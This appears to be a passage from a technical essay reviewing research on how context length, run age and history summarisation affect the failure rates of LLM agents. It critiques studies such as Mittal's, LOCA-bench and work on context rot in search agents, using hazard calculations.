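Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took problems that models mostly solve in short prompts and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the facts and the question. The problems covered school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, short programs and the sum of three variables from a list of 50. To check whether models could still find the facts, Du and colleagues separately asked them to copy each problem word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens,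 but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than in short prompts.

The essays used as filler may distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% at 30,000 tokens for Llama and Mistral-7B, another small open model. In the strictest test, they blocked the model's attention to the filler, which left only the distance between the facts and the question. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens still dropped by 8 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

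The effect was weaker in the larger commercial models of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors adding the variables at any length, and Gemini did better at school maths with 30,000 blank tokens than with none. The Claude figures are doubtful because its results on two of the four tasks are identical to the last digit.

The effect of length can also depend on the kind of filler. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens with several kinds of irrelevant text. Some models lost a lot of accuracy, particularly with English prose, while others were not hurt by the added length. An experiment with only one kind of filler could therefore over- or understate the harm from length.

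The best comparison for a current model comes from Belcak and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 on seven sets of questions about long inputs. The models either received the whole input in the prompt or read parts of it with command-line tools under a tight context limit. With the short context, GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 1.0 to 30.9 points higher, and Opus 4.5 scored from 0.4 points lower to 40.0 points higher. Part of the gain may come from the tools, which can search and count. Some inputs were also several times longer than Opus 4.5's context window.

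### Agents with more to read

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, brought this kind of test closer to agent work. In one of their 15 tasks, an agent had to collect exam dates from emails and course pages and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the emails, pages and databases grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each figure below comes from 75 runs:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
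|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 40% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 61% | 11% | 7% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to context length because the task didn't change, but the amount of work grew too. More courses mean more exams to record, and each is another chance to make a mistake. If the chance of error per token of material were constant, quadrupling the material would take the success rate to its fourth power. Opus 4.5 would then fall from 84% at 32,000 tokens to 50% at 128,000, and GPT-5.2 from 60% to 13%. Opus did worse than this, which could be chance with so few runs. GPT-5.2 did much better, which frailty could explain.

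Agents also stopped searching too early. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the amount they read levelled off even though the environment kept growing. In one run, an agent had to find certain products in a shop that stocked more than 200. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. This would count as a failure in a fairly short run, so long inputs can cause harm even at a low run age.

### Length effects when the context has a cap

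Even a real length effect need not produce wear-out. As an illustration, take the agent from the first section, with 4,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 more tokens per step. Let its hazard be 0.2% plus 0.02% for every 1,000 tokens in the context:

| Steps completed | Hazard with full history | Hazard with a 30,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| 27 | 0.82% | 0.80% |
| 100 | 2.28% | 0.80% |
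| 200 | 4.28% | 0.80% |

About 1% of the full-history runs survive 200 steps, compared with about 22% of the capped runs. Each added token of context has the same effect on the hazard in both, but the capped agent's hazard stops rising at step 26, when its context reaches the cap. If the agent summarised its context periodically, the average hazard would also stay level from one cycle to the next, unless the summaries got worse.

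Many agents cap the length of their context. *ACE* (2026) measured the input at each step for an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The input kept growing when the harness left the full history in place, and stayed fairly low when the harness managed the context. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems usually summarise their context well before the window is full.

The harm may also level off before the cap. In Du and colleagues' tests, much of the small models' loss occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. An agent whose instructions and tool descriptions already fill that much space would incur this part of the loss from its first step.

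### Mittal's three regimes

Mittal's study is the most direct test of whether failures depend on run age or context length. It covers nine models, six of them open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and analyses 10,664 runs across four families of tasks. To separate the number of steps from context length, Mittal presented the same operations with the full history, with a shortened history that carried the current state forward, and all together in one turn. This comparison used tasks of 2 to 32 steps and left out the hidden-chain task, the only one with tools.

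Success fell as the number of steps grew in all three regimes:

| Regime | Logit slope per doubling of steps | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Shortened history | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| One turn | −0.40 | 0.67 |

If an agent succeeded 80% of the time at 2 steps, its success rate at 32 steps would be about 41% under the first rate of decline and about 20% under the second. Mittal argues that if context length caused the decline, shortening the context should have slowed it. Because shortening the context made the decline steeper, he concludes that the number of steps causes it.

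That conclusion doesn't follow, because shortening the history also removed information. If the model carried forward only its own last answer, it could no longer check that answer against the earlier steps, so any error became permanent. Old turns also provide examples of the required format, and 21% of Mittal's runs contained a reply that the harness could not read as a valid action. The shorter context may still have helped, but on these tasks any benefit was smaller than the harm from losing information.

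The experiment also provides little evidence about an agent that has accumulated 150,000 tokens, because a run of 32 simple operations probably fills only a small part of most models' context windows.

The single-turn regime doesn't isolate length either. Mittal calls it "padded", but it puts the same operations into one prompt, which removes turns without adding much text. It also requires a different skill. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) found that performance collapsed when models had to carry out two actions per turn instead of one, though reasoning largely restored it. Even with reasoning, models vary widely in how much they can do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower starting success rate of Mittal's single-turn runs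 is therefore expected, and their similar slope doesn't show that length is harmless.

A cleaner test would pause a run partway through and continue it from three different contexts: the raw history, a short and accurate statement of everything the later steps need, and that statement padded to the length of the raw history. Comparing the short and padded statements would measure the effect of length, and comparing the padded statement with the raw history would measure the effect of the history's content.

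### Constant or rising hazard in Mittal's runs?

Mittal makes two claims that can't both be true of the same runs. He says success follows a geometric law with a fixed reliability per step, which means the hazard is constant. He also says the hazard accelerates, citing the drop in per-step accuracy from 0.58 to 0.44 during long runs.

Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after an error, so a constant hazard could produce this fall in accuracy. Suppose 37% of 30-step runs go wrong at the first step, perhaps because the model is too weak for the task, and the rest have a constant 1.4% chance of a first error at each step. If every step after an error counts as wrong, accuracy averages 0.58 over the first ten steps and 0.44 over the last ten, the same as Mittal's figures. Yet the pooled hazard in this example is very high at first and then low and flat.

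How Mittal scored the steps after an error therefore matters a great deal. He has released the raw runs, so an analyst could estimate the hazard of a first error separately for each model and task.

Mittal's forecasts have a similar problem. He applies the geometric law to a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps, but the law gives 0.61^8, which is about 0.02. No other fixed reliability fits both of his projections, because 0.42 at 8 steps requires about 0.90 per step and 0.24 at 100 steps requires about 0.986.

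He may have made a projection for each combination of model and task and then averaged them. A mixture of very different combinations would produce such numbers. In this invented mixture, the mean reliability is also 0.61:

| Share of combinations | Reliability per step | Success at 8 steps | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.999 | 99% | 90% |
| 25% | 0.95 | 66% | 1% |
| 49% | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
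| Average | 0.61 | 42% | 24% |

If something like this explains Mittal's projections, the 0.24 at 100 steps would mean that about a quarter of the combinations nearly always succeed and the others almost never do, so it would not be a forecast for any particular agent.

The hidden-chain task gives better evidence of a rising hazard, because Qwen2.5-72B did far worse at 16 hops than a constant hazard predicts from its results at 8. The agent discovers the chain one node at a time, so the first half of a 16-hop chain should be much like an 8-hop chain. That makes the prefix assumption more plausible here than for METR's tasks. A limit on turns could still have cut off the longer runs. And because Mittal didn't use this task to compare the three regimes, we can't tell whether length, earlier mistakes or something else caused the drop.

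### When the task needs the dropped text

A shorter context helped Gemma3 with the running sum and, in a very small test, GPT-4o mini with its vending machine, but it hurt the models in Mittal's study. This is most likely because later steps depend on the dropped text more in some tasks than in others. The running sum requires only the latest total. The vending agent could look up its stock and usually acted on recent emails. In Mittal's tasks, the answer depended on how complete and accurate the carried-over state was.

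This explanation comes after the fact, and the three tests differ in many other ways. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It starts from runs that succeeded with their full history and tests whether an agent can still succeed after a summary replaces the earlier part. Agents succeeded on 68.5% of the tasks with the best summariser and 56.7% on average across all summarisers. Some tasks failed with all four of the strongest summarisers: 7.3% of coding tasks, 15.2% of search tasks and 32.0% of office-style workspace tasks. The coding figure may be lowest because agents can recover lost details by rereading the files.

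These figures probably overstate the harm from summarising. Every run in the set had succeeded once, so a few would fail on a second attempt by chance, even with a perfect summary. A fair comparison would also rerun the runs from the same point with the full history.

Within each type of task, the length of the summarised history had almost no correlation with success (at most 0.03 in either direction), so summarising a long history was about as risky as summarising a short one. If summaries come at regular intervals and each adds the same risk, forgetting raises the average hazard but doesn't make it climb over the run. The hazard could still climb if omissions build up from one summary to the next, which a test with only one summary can't detect.

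Short contexts do little damage on tasks where agents can look things up again. Belcak and colleagues tested 22 combinations of benchmark and context limit on long-horizon tasks. Compared with full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to condense everything after each action, it lost 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 on Terminal-Bench.

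GPT-5.6 Sol did best on SWE-bench Verified when the harness summarised at 36,000 tokens, a gain of 4.4 points. But the median run's context peaked at only 22,000 tokens, so more than half of the runs finished without a summary. Summarising may therefore not explain much of the gain.

*LOCA-bench* has a similar limitation. With 128,000 tokens of material, summarising changed GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 36.0%, a difference of two runs out of 75. But the harness summarised only at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 without summarising, so many probably never reached that point. Letting the model write code that calls the tools and returns only the final result raised GPT-5.2's success rate to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. This keeps bulky tool output out of the context, but code can also go through every page of a catalogue, so the gain isn't only due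 to the shorter context.

### Giving up in search agents

The clearest evidence that accumulated context raises the failure hazard comes from web search. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four large open models hard questions that can take dozens of searches. When the agents kept their full history, they often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they described as uncertain, long before the context window was full.

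Xia and colleagues then varied the point at which the harness summarised the history. The results below are for Qwen3.5-397B on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard-to-find facts, with five runs per question. The last column divides the share of runs that gave up or guessed wrongly by the average number of tool calls, which gives a rough hazard:

| Summarise at | Correct | Gave up or guessed wrongly | No answer after 100 turns | Tool calls per run | Rate per call |
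|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 | 0.04% |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 50.6 | 0.14% |
| 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 | 0.48% |
| Never | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 | 2.5% |

The rate is about 60 times as high with full history as with the lowest threshold. The researchers set the thresholds in advance and used the same questions throughout, so neither trouble during a run nor harder questions can explain the difference. Run age can't explain it either, because the runs with the lowest rate lasted longest.

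Summarising raised accuracy by only 10 to 12 points, and most of these failures did not become successes. Many agents kept searching until they reached the limit of 100 turns. If those runs are counted as censored, summarising almost eliminates failure, but the benefit is much smaller if they are counted as failures.

What the context contains seems to matter more than how long it is. In an earlier version of the paper, Xia and colleagues deleted the agents' old reasoning but kept their search results. Qwen's runs on BrowseComp then grew from 57,800 to 71,700 tokens on average, yet overall the agents gave up or guessed less often. Old reasoning may discourage an agent because it records one failed search after another. Telling the agents to continue had almost no effect. The share of runs in which Qwen gave up or guessed wrongly fell only from 53.4% to 53.0%.

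Xia and colleagues also plot outcomes against run length and find that accuracy drops sharply in longer runs. This plot doesn't measure the hazard, because at each length it counts only the runs that ended there and leaves out those still going. If agents give up at a constant 2% per step, and the chance of finding the answer falls from 6% to 1% per step as runs on easy questions finish, failures rise from 25% to 67% of the runs that end at each step.

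None of these summarisation experiments reports the hazard by run age. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should track reliability over an agent's whole deployment, because its state changes as it compresses history and its memory grows, even when its weights stay the same. A deployment lasts longer than a single run, and routine maintenance also changes the agent.

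*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) combined between 1 and 50 search questions in one session, much like the earlier example of an agent that works through unrelated tickets. One agent kept its full history, while another did parts of the work in separate contexts and kept only short results. The second agent's advantage grew with the number of questions, as it would if accumulated context did harm. But the second agent had also been trained to work this way, and a total score doesn't show whether later questions went worse than earlier ones. Putting the questions in random order and scoring each by its position would show whether the agent got worse during the session.
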